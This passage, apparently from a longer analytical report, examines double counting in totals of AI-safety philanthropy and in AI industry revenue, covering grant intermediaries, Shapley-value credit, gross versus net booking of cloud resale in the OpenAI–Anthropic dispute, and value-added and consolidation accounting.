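The total depends more on what Coefficient's row includes than on all the small overlaps together. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports grants for technical AI safety alone. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). Manifund uses the public grant lists.

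| What the figure covers | 2024, $ million | 2025, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 46 | 157 |
| AI fund, public list | | 324 |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 |
| AI fund and general catastrophic-risk fund, public lists | | 409 |

Replacing $409 million with $351 million lowers the 2025 total to $508 million. Counting only technical research would require using $157 million instead and narrowing every other row in the same way. The public lists also undercount funding because they omit some AI grants. Manifund points out that Coefficient's own figure of $351 million exceeds what the public list shows for the entire AI fund.

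Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started. Money from a donor who takes advice from both Coefficient and Longview could appear in both organisations' totals. This possible double counting is the main reason to treat the $484 million as a minimum only if the stated assumptions hold.

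### Expected donations in 2026

The 2026 column totals $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 column, but it consists largely of plans and estimates. Coefficient accounts for $1 billion and the OpenAI Foundation for an estimated $250 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give "up to $100m" across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The summer edition listed $350 million for Longview, calculated by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on its website, so the change of source lowered the 2026 total by $150 million.

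The 2026 column overstates the work funded for that year because it counts multi-year grants in full. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its commitments for the year include more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Those two grants add more than $138 million to the 2026 total but pay for roughly $58 million of work a year, if the recipients spend the money evenly.

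New intermediaries create new overlaps. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, runs a grant round on behalf of several funders. It tentatively listed contributions of $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and at least $5.3 million from four smaller donors. These add up to about $24.3 million, just over half of the $45 million that Lightcone Commons later expected to grant.

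Tallinn also pays for $34.10 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Moskovitz for $29.03 million. Their gifts through Lightcone Commons are additional, so adding the rows does not count them twice. The LTFF's $2 million, however, is probably counted twice. The fund closed in August 2026 with $3.7 million left, most of which was to go through Lightcone Commons. Manifund lists $4 million under the LTFF and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and seems to have based that figure on the same balance. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has no row, so its $2 million is counted only once.

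Applying the 2025 method to both columns gives these ranges:

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,852 |
| Overlaps with a known amount | 2 | 5 |
| Total after removing known overlaps | 564 | 1,847 |
| Largest further overlap through regranting funds | 20 | 103 |
| Largest further overlap through Longview and Astralis | 60 | 300 |
| Lowest consolidated total | 484 | 1,444 |

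The known overlaps for 2026 are the LTFF's $2 million and AISTOF's grants through Manifund, extended to a full year. They again make up 0.3% of the column. But the largest possible overlap rises from 15% to 22%, because more of the expected money passes through pooled funds and advisers. If Coefficient's $1 billion included Moskovitz's share of the SFF round, the lowest total would fall by another $29 million.

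BlueDot is an intermediary in 2026 and is expected to make $11 million in grants. Some of this money may come from the grant that Coefficient awarded in 2025, which isn't in the 2026 column. Adding the 2025 and 2026 columns would then count that money twice, even if neither column does so alone. BlueDot has raised $71 million altogether, so there is no way to say which donor's dollars it passed on. In September 2026, Coefficient also gave BlueDot a grant to take over a programme for people changing careers. Any of that money that BlueDot grants before the year ends will appear twice in the 2026 column.

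Adding up announced grants from Lightcone Commons could also count some money twice. Selected people can make immediate grants, which the next round reimburses from its first allocations to the same project. If a project gets an immediate grant of $50,000 and the round later allocates it $200,000, the project receives $200,000 in total, but adding the two announcements gives $250,000.

### Small funds on their own

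Overlaps that are negligible in a total of $566 million can be significant in a smaller one. AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF together report $22 million for 2025, of which 8% is known overlap. AISTOF supplied 30% of the donations through Manifund that year and 39% in the first ten months of 2026, so it would be very misleading to compare the two as independent sources of money for small projects.

The overlap also affects measured growth. Manifund handled $5.9 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. At the same monthly rate, it would finish 2026 at about $8.5 million, 43% above the year before. Without AISTOF's grants, the increase is 24%. The 43% figure is correct for Manifund's workload, but much of that growth would already be counted in AISTOF's row.

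Money can also return to a fund and go out again. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* explains that donors can use the platform to invest in companies, and that repayments and sale proceeds generally go back to the donor's account. For example, AISTOF invested $400,000 in the company EquiStamp. If it got the $400,000 back and granted it to a charity, the account would show $800,000 of outlays from $400,000 of original donations. Both recipients would have received money, but a source-based count would be $400,000.

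### How an earlier total handled overlaps

An overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, dealt with similar overlaps when the field was smaller. In 2023, the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and granted $6.67 million across all its causes. The overview's author subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total and kept the LTFF's own grants. A reader's table based partly on the same figures instead counted Open Philanthropy's full amount and only the part of the LTFF's money that came from other sources.

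Both corrections avoid double counting, but only one excludes money spent on other causes. About two thirds of the LTFF's grants were for AI safety. If Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million was spent in the same proportions, about $1 million of it paid for other work. Counting Open Philanthropy's whole gift as AI funding would include that $1 million, which counting only the LTFF's AI grants leaves out.

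Tallinn was the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a $5 million programme, and the author counted the programme in SFF's total instead of giving it a separate entry. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, announced a $20 million AI safety programme for 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Under the net principle, the agency's entry should be $15 million, unless the analyst subtracts the $5 million from Open Philanthropy's total instead.

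Netting out transfers was worthwhile, but the definition of the field and missing grants affected the total much more. The reader's table projected $189 million for 2024, including $30 million for safety teams at AI companies. A later analysis of actual grants, which excluded those teams, found $111 million. It put Open Philanthropy's contribution at $63.6 million, but Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The $104 million gap is more than thirty times what Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF in 2023.

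### Joint programmes

When several organisations pay for one programme, each may announce the programme's full budget. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, the grant-maker Halcyon Futures, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. If each of those seven listed the whole fund, their entries would total over £189 million.

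Removing the double counting requires knowing how much each backer paid, and those amounts are not public. Adding the £27 million to Manifund's table could count whatever AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences contributed twice, but leaving it out would omit the companies' money. It is probably better to add it as a row and state the possible overlap, because most of the named backers have no row in the table.

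Joint calls for proposals can also be double counted, even before any money is spent. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the UK research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org together offered up to $10 million for proposals on the safety of systems with many AI agents. Someone adding up a press release from each funder could count this as $50 million. Because the $10 million is a maximum, a total should use the awards once the funders announce them.

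Money can be counted an extra time when a separate organization administers a fund's grants. For the AI Safety Fund, AI companies and philanthropies supplied the money, the Frontier Model Forum ran the initiative, and the Meridian Institute at first administered the grants. The same dollar could therefore appear in a donor's list, the Forum's announcements and Meridian's accounts.

Some partners provide computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 Nvidia committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund left this commitment out of its table. Spread evenly, it would add $50 million a year, nearly as much as the table lists for Longview in 2025, but that figure depends on the price assigned to the compute.

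### Safety teams inside companies

AI companies also pay their own staff to do safety research. Grant databases miss this spending, so analysts have estimated it from headcount. The overview updated in January 2025 estimated the number of safety researchers at four companies and multiplied it by the cost of each:

| Company | Safety researchers | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 |
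| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 |

The central estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Multiplying these costs by the smallest team sizes gives $12.5 million, and using the largest gives $48.5 million. The stated range starts higher because all four teams are unlikely to be at their smallest at once, and it ends higher because pay is uncertain too.

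The cost per person is roughly twice a guessed salary, to cover benefits, offices, computing and other expenses. The author chose this multiplier after looking at the tax returns of two non-profit research groups. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. Using 1.6 would lower the central estimate to about $26 million, and 3.3 would raise it to about $53 million.

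Neither non-profit is a good guide to the cost of computing at a leading AI company, so the author thought the estimate was probably too low. The estimate also dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees, so it can't serve as a figure for 2026. Updating the headcount would help, but someone would still have to decide how much of a researcher's time counts as safety when the same work makes a product more reliable.

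A headcount estimate is a final-spender count, and adding it to philanthropic grants causes little double counting as long as companies pay their safety staff from their own funds. Grants that companies make to outside researchers need a separate entry. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants offered $10 million for outside work, which a count of OpenAI's own staff doesn't cover. An analyst who used a company's announced safety budget instead of a headcount estimate would need to check whether the budget already included such grants.

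### Advisers who direct other people's money

Longview's $60 million doesn't fit the subtraction rule well, because most of it never passes through Longview. Its staff recommend a grant and the donor pays the charity directly, so there is no payment to Longview to subtract. If the donor's foundation also reports the grant, the same money appears in two rows. Keeping directed money in a separate column, and adding it to the total only when the donor has no row, avoids this double counting.

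Longview also runs pooled funds, which are ordinary intermediaries. Longview Philanthropy reports that one of them, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Presumably few of those donors publish their own grant lists, so a total that left out Longview's whole row would miss most of this money.

Money spent on advising donors is additional to the grants those donors make. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) records a grant of $15.2 million for Longview's operating costs, which a later Open Philanthropy list shows as $16.0 million. This money pays Longview's staff, so it does not duplicate the grants made by Longview's donors. Whether to include it in AI safety funding depends on how the total treats overheads and how much of Longview's work is about AI.

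### Credit for other people's donations

An organisation can influence a grant without paying or directing any of it. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient granted $160 million in 2026. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) treats the early money as if it had bought a stake in a start-up, and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million regranting budget to date.

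This calculation is a way to judge whether the early grant was a good bet, but nobody gave the $7.6 million. A funding total should include $143,000 for 2023 and $160 million for 2026. If credit were added to dollars, the total would also depend on how generously people interpreted their own influence, because everyone who helped Timaeus early on could make a similar calculation.

The usual way to measure influence is to ask what would have happened without it. For example, a donor might give 40 to AI safety without advice but 100 after talking to an adviser. The field would lose 60 without the adviser and 100 without the donor. Both figures are correct, but adding them together as credit gives a total of 160, when the donor gave only 100.

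Some writers on effective giving have proposed using the Shapley value instead, a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It imagines the participants arriving one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Adviser adds | Donor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, then donor | 0 | 100 |
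| Donor, then adviser | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 70 |

The shares always add up to the amount given, so organisations that use the method consistently cannot together claim credit for more money than was given. This makes the method attractive for comparing advisers and donors across a whole field.

One objection is that the shares depend on who is included in the calculation. If a second adviser could have persuaded the donor just as well, the donor's share rises from 70 to 80 and each adviser gets 10. The first adviser's share falls from 30 to 10, even though nobody gave any more money. An evaluator who overlooks the second adviser will therefore get a different answer from one who includes them.

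Critics also argue that shared credit is a poor guide to what to do next. If two advisers are equally persuasive, closing either one would leave the field's funding unchanged, yet each has a credit of 10. On this view, a donor deciding whether to fund the second adviser should use the loss of zero rather than the credit of 10. Supporters can reply that if everyone reasons this way about both advisers, they may both close, and the field will lose 60. Calculating what the field would lose without each organisation works for one decision at a time, but fails when several people make the same decision together.

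The adviser's 30 depends on the claim that the donor would otherwise have given 40, which no grant database can confirm. With ten funders, the calculation requires a similar guess about what each of the 1,023 possible groups would have given without the rest.

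## Gross and net revenue when AI services are resold

When a sale involves a second seller, an accounting rule determines whether a company reports the full price as revenue or only the part it keeps. Advisers have no such rule for how much of a donor's gift to claim as their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their AI models partly through cloud companies, and in 2026 they argued publicly over how to apply the accounting rule to those sales. Anyone who compares or adds up AI revenue needs to know which method each company uses.

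### Who controls the service

The American and international accounting boards wrote their revenue standards, ASC 606 and IFRS 15, together, so the two apply almost the same test. A seller that controls the good or service before the customer receives it is the principal, and it books the whole price as revenue and what it pays its supplier as a cost. A seller that arranges for another company to serve the customer is an agent, and it books only its fee or commission as revenue.

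Control means the ability to direct the use of something and to obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits. A service doesn't exist until someone performs it, so under the standards, the test is whether the seller holds a right to the service and can direct the provider to serve the customer on the seller's behalf. A seller also has control if it combines another company's service with its own work to make what the customer ordered. A firm that buys answers from an AI model and builds them into a legal research tool would normally be the principal for the tool.

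Where control is unclear, the standards list three indicators that a seller is the principal:

- It has the main responsibility for delivering what the customer was promised.
- It bears the risk of ending up with stock or capacity that it can't sell.
- It has discretion over the price.

None of these factors settles the matter alone, and two examples in the standards show how they work together. In the first, a travel company agrees to buy a fixed number of airline tickets, must pay for them whether or not it resells them, and sets its own prices. It is a principal, even though the airline flies the plane. In the second, a company sells restaurant vouchers at prices it agrees with the restaurants, and buys each voucher only when a customer orders it. It is an agent and records only its 30% commission as revenue. A cloud company that bought a block of a model's capacity in advance and resold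 it at its own price would resemble the ticket seller, while one that only listed the model in its online marketplace would resemble the voucher seller.

The three indicators don't include who bills the customer or, since the boards removed credit risk in 2016, who bears the risk that the customer won't pay. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic still books the full value of these sales, on the grounds that it sets the prices and delivers the service, which are two of the three indicators.

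The test leaves room for judgement. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna points out that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. The outcome depends on their contracts and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

### One sale of $100

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud marketplace, and the cloud keeps $16 and passes $84 to the developer. This is roughly the split that Reuters calculated for Anthropic's cloud sales in 2025. The two companies could book the sale in four ways:

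| How they book it | Developer's revenue | Cloud's revenue | Sum | Overlap to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is the principal, cloud is its agent | 100 | 16 | 116 | 16 |
| Cloud is the principal, developer is its supplier | 84 | 100 | 184 | 84 |
| Both book the full price | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Each books only its own share | 84 | 16 | 100 | 0 |

The customer pays 100 in every row. Correct accounting doesn't prevent double counting, because the principal's revenue includes money it pays to the other company, which also records it as revenue. The two companies' revenues add up to the final sale only in the last row, an unusual case in which neither company claims to be the principal.

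In principle, two companies can't both control the same service when it reaches the customer, so they shouldn't both book 100. But each company applies the test to its own contracts, with its own auditor, and nobody checks that their answers match. An analyst therefore can't infer how the cloud provider books the sale from how the developer books it.

Booking a sale gross or net changes the developer's revenue but not its profit after all costs. Suppose the developer in the example also spends $40 on the compute that runs the model. If it books the sale gross and treats the cloud's $16 fee as a marketing cost, its gross profit is $60, or 60% of revenue. If it books the sale net, its gross profit is $44, or 52% of revenue. Either way, it has $44 left after the fee. Comparisons of profit margins between AI companies can therefore mislead, just as comparisons of revenue can.

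That $40 may also go to the same cloud. The cloud's revenue from the sale is then $56, a $16 fee plus $40 in rent, and the two companies together report $156. Subtracting only the marketplace fee would leave the rent counted twice.

### Value added

As with grants, a longer chain of resales means more double counting. Suppose a cloud provider rents computing capacity to a model developer for 60. The developer sells access to its model for 100 to an application company, which sells its application to the public for 150.

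| Company | Sales | Purchases from the company before it | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Model developer | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Application company | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Sum | 310 | 160 | 150 |

Gross sales are 310, but the public paid only 150. Value added is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies to make its product. Across the chain it adds up to 60 + 40 + 50 = 150, the amount the public paid, because payments between companies in the chain cancel out. National accountants use the same subtraction to calculate gross domestic product.

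An analyst could get the same answer by counting only final sales, but that requires knowing who the final customers are. If the developer also sold 30 of access directly to the public, its sales would be 130, and the analyst would have to find out that 100 of this came from the application company. Calculating value added requires only each company's own sales and purchases. The developer's value added would be 70 (130 − 60), and the total would be 180, which is again the amount the public paid.

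Value added is also the same whether a company books its sales gross or net. In the $100 example, the developer adds $84 before other costs, whether it books $100 and subtracts the $16 fee or books $84 and subtracts nothing. Few AI companies publish their purchases from one another in enough detail to calculate value added.

The total depends on which companies are included. If the cloud pays 20 to an electricity company that is not included, the cloud's value added falls to 40 and the chain's falls to 130. The other 20 belongs to the electricity company. Final sales are still 150, so an analyst has to decide whether the total should measure what customers spend or what the included companies contribute.

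National accounts subtract electricity from a cloud provider's sales but not chips, which they treat as investment because they last for years. Suppose the cloud provider pays a chip maker 200 for chips that last four years and earns 60 a year from renting them out. Ignoring the chip maker's own suppliers, gross value added over the four years is 200 for the chip maker and 240 for the cloud provider, or 440 in total. But the cloud provider's customers paid 240, part of which repaid the cost of the chips. Subtracting the 200 of wear on the chips gives net value added of 240. Adding a chip maker's revenue to a cloud provider's therefore counts the chips twice over their lifetime, even under the rules for gross domestic product.

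### The quarrel over $8 billion

OpenAI has reported its revenue from cloud resale net, while Anthropic reports it gross. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, a summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI books the full price of its direct sales and gives Microsoft 20% of it. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, OpenAI booked only the 20% it received. A $100 purchase therefore added $100 to OpenAI's revenue if the customer bought directly, and $20 if they bought from Microsoft. Anthropic books the full price of sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and lists their shares as sales and marketing costs.

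OpenAI's treatment makes sense if Microsoft is the principal for Azure sales, as OpenAI believes. In that case, OpenAI is closer to a supplier that earns a royalty than to an agent, because its customer is Microsoft, which then sells to the businesses that use the model.

In spring 2026 Anthropic seemed about to overtake OpenAI. Gizmodo reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in a memo that Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue. OpenAI put the overstatement at about $8 billion, when Anthropic's run-rate was reportedly just over $30 billion. Anthropic told Reuters that it followed established accounting practice and booked gross revenue because it was the principal in the sales.

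The figure of $8 billion also appears in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026), where it is the most that OpenAI would add to its own run-rate by counting gross revenue. If OpenAI booked 20 cents of each dollar, the uncounted $8 billion was the other 80 cents, so Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models at a rate of up to $10 billion a year. That calculation contains no information about Anthropic's fees. The two accounts may have a common origin, with the direction of the adjustment reversed along the way, but they can't both be restatements of the same number.

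In a third estimate, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by 6% to 10%. Anthropic's annualised revenue was by then heading past $65 billion and OpenAI's past $40 billion, so Anthropic would still have been $19 billion to $21 billion ahead after the correction.

All these figures are run-rates, which project a short period over a whole year. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* gives Anthropic's formula as 28 days of usage fees multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. When a company grows this fast, the choice of period can matter more than the choice between gross and net. Anthropic's actual revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, or $19 billion at an annual rate. Its run-rate had passed $30 billion by early April, and the $11 billion gap between the two is larger than the amount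 in dispute.

Run-rates also fall outside accounting standards. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who thought that neither company's recurring revenue would pass an audit by a big accounting firm. His criticism included OpenAI, although Dresser's memo presented its figures as closer than Anthropic's to what a public company would have to report.

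### What Anthropic's filings settle

Anthropic has since published accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. US companies must publish this document before selling shares to the public. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, First Read* that the company records cloud-marketplace sales gross. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, up from $11,555 million in the second quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

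The listing does not mean that the SEC endorsed gross booking. The S-1's cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. But the filings allow a better estimate of how much of Anthropic's revenue goes to its cloud partners.

Reuters found that Anthropic's sales through cloud providers were about $2.16 billion in 2025, 47% of its revenue, and calculated the fees at roughly $351 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an earlier report that put the fees at $360 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that in the first half of 2026 the cloud providers' share of revenue was 48% and fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion. A year earlier, Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships was $120 million, which limits how large the fees could have been then,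 so the fees for the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion. The last column below applies each percentage to the run-rate that OpenAI criticized.

| Evidence | Amount | Share of Anthropic's revenue | $30 billion run-rate, restated net |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memo | $8 billion of $30 billion | 27% | $22 billion |
| Axios's source | None given | 6–10% | $27–28 billion |
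| Epoch AI, 2025 | $360 million of $4.5 billion | 8% | $27.6 billion |
| Reuters, 2025 | $351 million of nearly $4.6 billion | 7.6% | $27.7 billion |
| Hindustan Times, first half of 2026 | $2.7–2.8 billion of $16.3 billion | About 17% | About $25 billion |

The 2025 figures agree closely and fall within the range from Axios's source. The 2026 figure is twice as high. Some of the difference may come from channel partners other than the clouds, so 17% is an upper limit for the clouds' fees. The $3.2 billion that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the half-year is not a suitable measure of these fees because it also includes ordinary marketing.

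The rest of the increase must come from a higher fee per dollar, because the cloud providers' share of sales barely changed. If all of the fees went to cloud providers, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar they sold in the first half of 2026, up from 16 cents in 2025. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic gives its cloud partners around half of its gross margin on these sales. Under those terms, a 32% gross margin would produce a fee of 16 cents per dollar, and a 70% margin would produce a fee of 35 cents. The difference between gross and net revenue would then widen as Anthropic's models became cheaper to run.

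These terms also cast doubt on the memo. With 48% of sales going through the clouds, a fee of 27% of all revenue would mean that the clouds kept 56 cents of each dollar they sold, but half of a gross margin cannot be more than 50 cents. The $8 billion figure is therefore probably too high, although a half-year average might not reflect an unusual month. The filings support a deduction of at most about $5 billion from a $30 billion run-rate.

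Epoch AI inferred from the $360 million that clouds sold roughly $1 billion of Claude in 2025, but the amount in the filing is more than twice that. This also affects compute estimates, because Epoch AI assigns the compute behind cloud sales according to each company's accounting, a decision that may change those estimates by 10% to 25%.

OpenAI's side of the comparison remains unverified. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports the company's announcement that it had filed confidentially in June, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* says that it has postponed its listing until 2027. Since April 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's revised deal with Microsoft has given it no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models. A $100 sale on Azure now adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue, so restating that revenue gross would include sales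 that earn OpenAI nothing. If Microsoft books the full price, the two companies' combined revenue from that sale has fallen from $120 to $100, even though the customer pays the same.

It is therefore hard to say which company was ahead in the spring. OpenAI's run-rate was about $25 billion in March, level with Anthropic's $30 billion after a 17% deduction. Adding Albergotti's $8 billion to OpenAI's figure puts both companies on a gross basis and OpenAI ahead, with up to $33 billion against Anthropic's $30 billion. The one clearly wrong method is to make both corrections, because that compares OpenAI's gross $33 billion with Anthropic's net $22 billion. Anthropic's lead is clearer in later figures, since even the memo's 27% deduction only reduces its $65 billion to $48 billion, against OpenAI's $40 billion.

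If every AI developer reported revenue by the same method, a ranking would be fair, but a total of AI revenue would still count some money twice. For Anthropic's cloud sales in 2025, the amount counted twice was about $0.35 billion if the clouds booked only their fees, and $2.16 billion if they booked the full price. These figures exclude double counting from compute rent.

### Reconciling revenue across 68 vendors

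In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) tried to remove such overlaps from the whole market for AI sold to businesses, using information available by 17 May 2026. Published estimates for 2025 ranged from $37 billion (Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm) to $1,478 billion (Gartner, a research firm). IDC, another research firm, estimated $307 billion.

Most of this 40-fold range comes from different definitions. Menlo asked American businesses what they spent on generative AI. Gartner counted the full price of any product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter added $1,200 to its total. To reconcile Gartner's figure with IDC's, Dubach subtracts $389 billion of devices, about $200 billion of services, $268 billion of servers and $232 billion of other products. These add up to $1,089 billion, but the gap between the two estimates is $1,171 billion, so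 $82 billion remains unexplained.

Dubach's own count covers 68 vendors, 42 public and 26 private. Dubach grades the evidence for each in six tiers, from SEC filings at the top to extrapolations at the bottom. The total is between $100 billion and $135 billion. The lower end subtracts the largest plausible resale overlap and converts run-rates into estimated revenue, while the upper end removes only duplicated chip sales. Dubach's preferred figure is $123 billion.

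The floor is $63.2 billion if we count only SEC filings and dollar amounts that executives have disclosed. Microsoft contributes $26 billion and Amazon's cloud contributes $15 billion. Another $19 billion comes from a group that includes the software companies Palantir and IBM and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu, and many smaller product lines add about $3 billion. Including server makers and the part of the cloud company CoreWeave's revenue that doesn't come from Microsoft raises the floor to about $72.5 billion.

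Chip makers' revenue illustrates the scale of the duplication. Annualising their latest quarters gives about $249 billion for Nvidia's data-centre business, $34 billion for Broadcom's AI chips and $23 billion for AMD's data-centre business. The total is $306 billion, nearly five times the floor. Chip makers sell to cloud providers and server makers, whose prices already have to cover the cost of the chips, so hardly any of this revenue remains after netting.

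The other deductions vary in quality:

| Overlap | Before, $ billion | After, $ billion | Disclosed or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 37 | 26 | Microsoft disclosed the 37. Dubach's article gives no source for the deduction of 11 and refers to a longer report for sourcing |
| Amazon and Google with Anthropic | Not stated | 7 less | Assumed, as Dubach says |
| Makers of servers and network equipment | 77 | 10.75 | The companies disclosed their sales. The value of the chips inside seems to be Dubach's estimate |
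| CoreWeave and Microsoft | 5.1 | About 1.7 | CoreWeave disclosed its revenue and the 67% that came from Microsoft |

The server makers' $77 billion falls to about $10.75 billion because most of the price of an AI server covers the chips inside it, which are already counted in the chip makers' revenue. This value-added calculation is sensitive to the estimate of chip costs. If chips and other counted parts made up 80% of the price instead of the 86% that Dubach's result implies, the server makers would contribute $15.4 billion.

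The broader floor exceeds the narrow one by only $9.3 billion, although it is supposed to add $10.75 billion for the server makers and $1.7 billion from CoreWeave. Dubach leaves Arista, a maker of network equipment, out of the broader floor, which may account for the discrepancy.

Anthropic's filings provide a check on the assumed $7 billion. Dubach puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $19 billion. If 48% of that went through clouds that booked the full price, the overlap would be about $9 billion. If the clouds booked only their fees, at 17% of revenue, the overlap would be about $3 billion. The assumed figure lies between the two, and a better estimate requires knowing how Amazon and Google book these sales.

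It is also unclear where Dubach subtracted the $7 billion. The listed parts of the narrow floor add up to $63 billion (26 + 15 + 19 + 3), and only Microsoft's part shows a deduction. The floor remains $63 billion if Amazon's $15 billion is already net of its overlap with Anthropic, but otherwise subtracting the $7 billion would lower it to about $56 billion.

A more serious problem is that the narrow floor subtracts $11 billion from Microsoft for its overlap with OpenAI, even though OpenAI isn't in the floor. The floor excludes both OpenAI and Anthropic because the evidence for their run-rates is too weak to include them. A sale is counted twice only if both companies are in the total, so the deduction removes money that the floor doesn't count anywhere else. Restoring it would raise the floor to about $74 billion. Dubach could defend leaving it out if the $11 billion were rent that OpenAI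 paid to Microsoft, since OpenAI isn't the kind of business customer the floor is meant to cover. But Dubach calls it a resale overlap, which suggests that businesses bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft, and those purchases belong in the floor. The deduction is correct in the $123 billion figure, which includes OpenAI.

Dubach uses the floor to ask whether AI revenue can support the roughly $690 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. The narrow floor covers 9.2% of that amount. A floor of $56 billion would cover 8.1%, and one of $74 billion would cover 10.8%, so the disputed deductions hardly affect the answer. Dubach compares this with the telecoms boom of the 1990s, when revenue covered about 28% of investment at its peak. Missing disclosures matter more than the overlaps. Google, Meta and Oracle had given no dollar figure for their AI revenue, and Dubach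 estimates that the floor would approach $90 billion to $100 billion if they and a few software companies published one.

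## Company groups, joint ventures and investments that return as purchases

Large technology companies report revenue and investment for a whole group of companies. The parent consolidates its accounts, line by line, with those of its subsidiaries, the companies it controls. Unlike an analyst of grants, the parent has records of every internal payment.

In this example, a cloud company owns an AI developer and rents it computing capacity for 30.

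| | Cloud company | AI developer | Sum | Internal rent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 50 | 150 | −30 | 120 |
| Costs | 70 | 60 | 130 | −30 | 100 |
| Profit | 30 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

As with grants, removing the internal payment doesn't change the balance, which here is a profit of 20. Outsiders paid the group 120. Adding the developer's 50 to that figure gives 170, which counts the 50 twice.

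Consolidation also removes profit that members of a group make from one another. If one subsidiary makes a chip for 10 and sells it to another for 40, the group's accounts show a chip that cost 10 and no profit until an outsider pays.

### Control, influence and small stakes

A parent consolidates a company it controls, and control usually comes from holding more than half of the votes. In some companies, such as a special-purpose company that exists to own one building, votes give little control. American accounting rules then require the company's "primary beneficiary" to consolidate it, even if the beneficiary owns few shares. The primary beneficiary is the party that directs the activities that most affect the company's results and also stands to make significant gains or losses from it.

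An investor with influence but no control, typically with 20% to 50% of the votes, uses the equity method. It reports its share of the company's profit or loss on a single line, and none of the company's revenue, debt or capital spending. A smaller stake is simply an investment whose value may change. The cloud company's accounts would therefore depend on its stake in the developer:

| Stake | Revenue it reports | How the developer's loss of 10 appears |
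|---|---|---|
| 80%, with control | 120 | In full, with 2 assigned to the other owners |
| 20%, with influence | 100 | One line showing a loss of 2 |
| 5%, without influence | 100 | Not at all, unless the stake loses value |

In the last two rows, an analyst should add the developer's 50 and subtract the 30 of rent, because the cloud company's accountants have not removed it.

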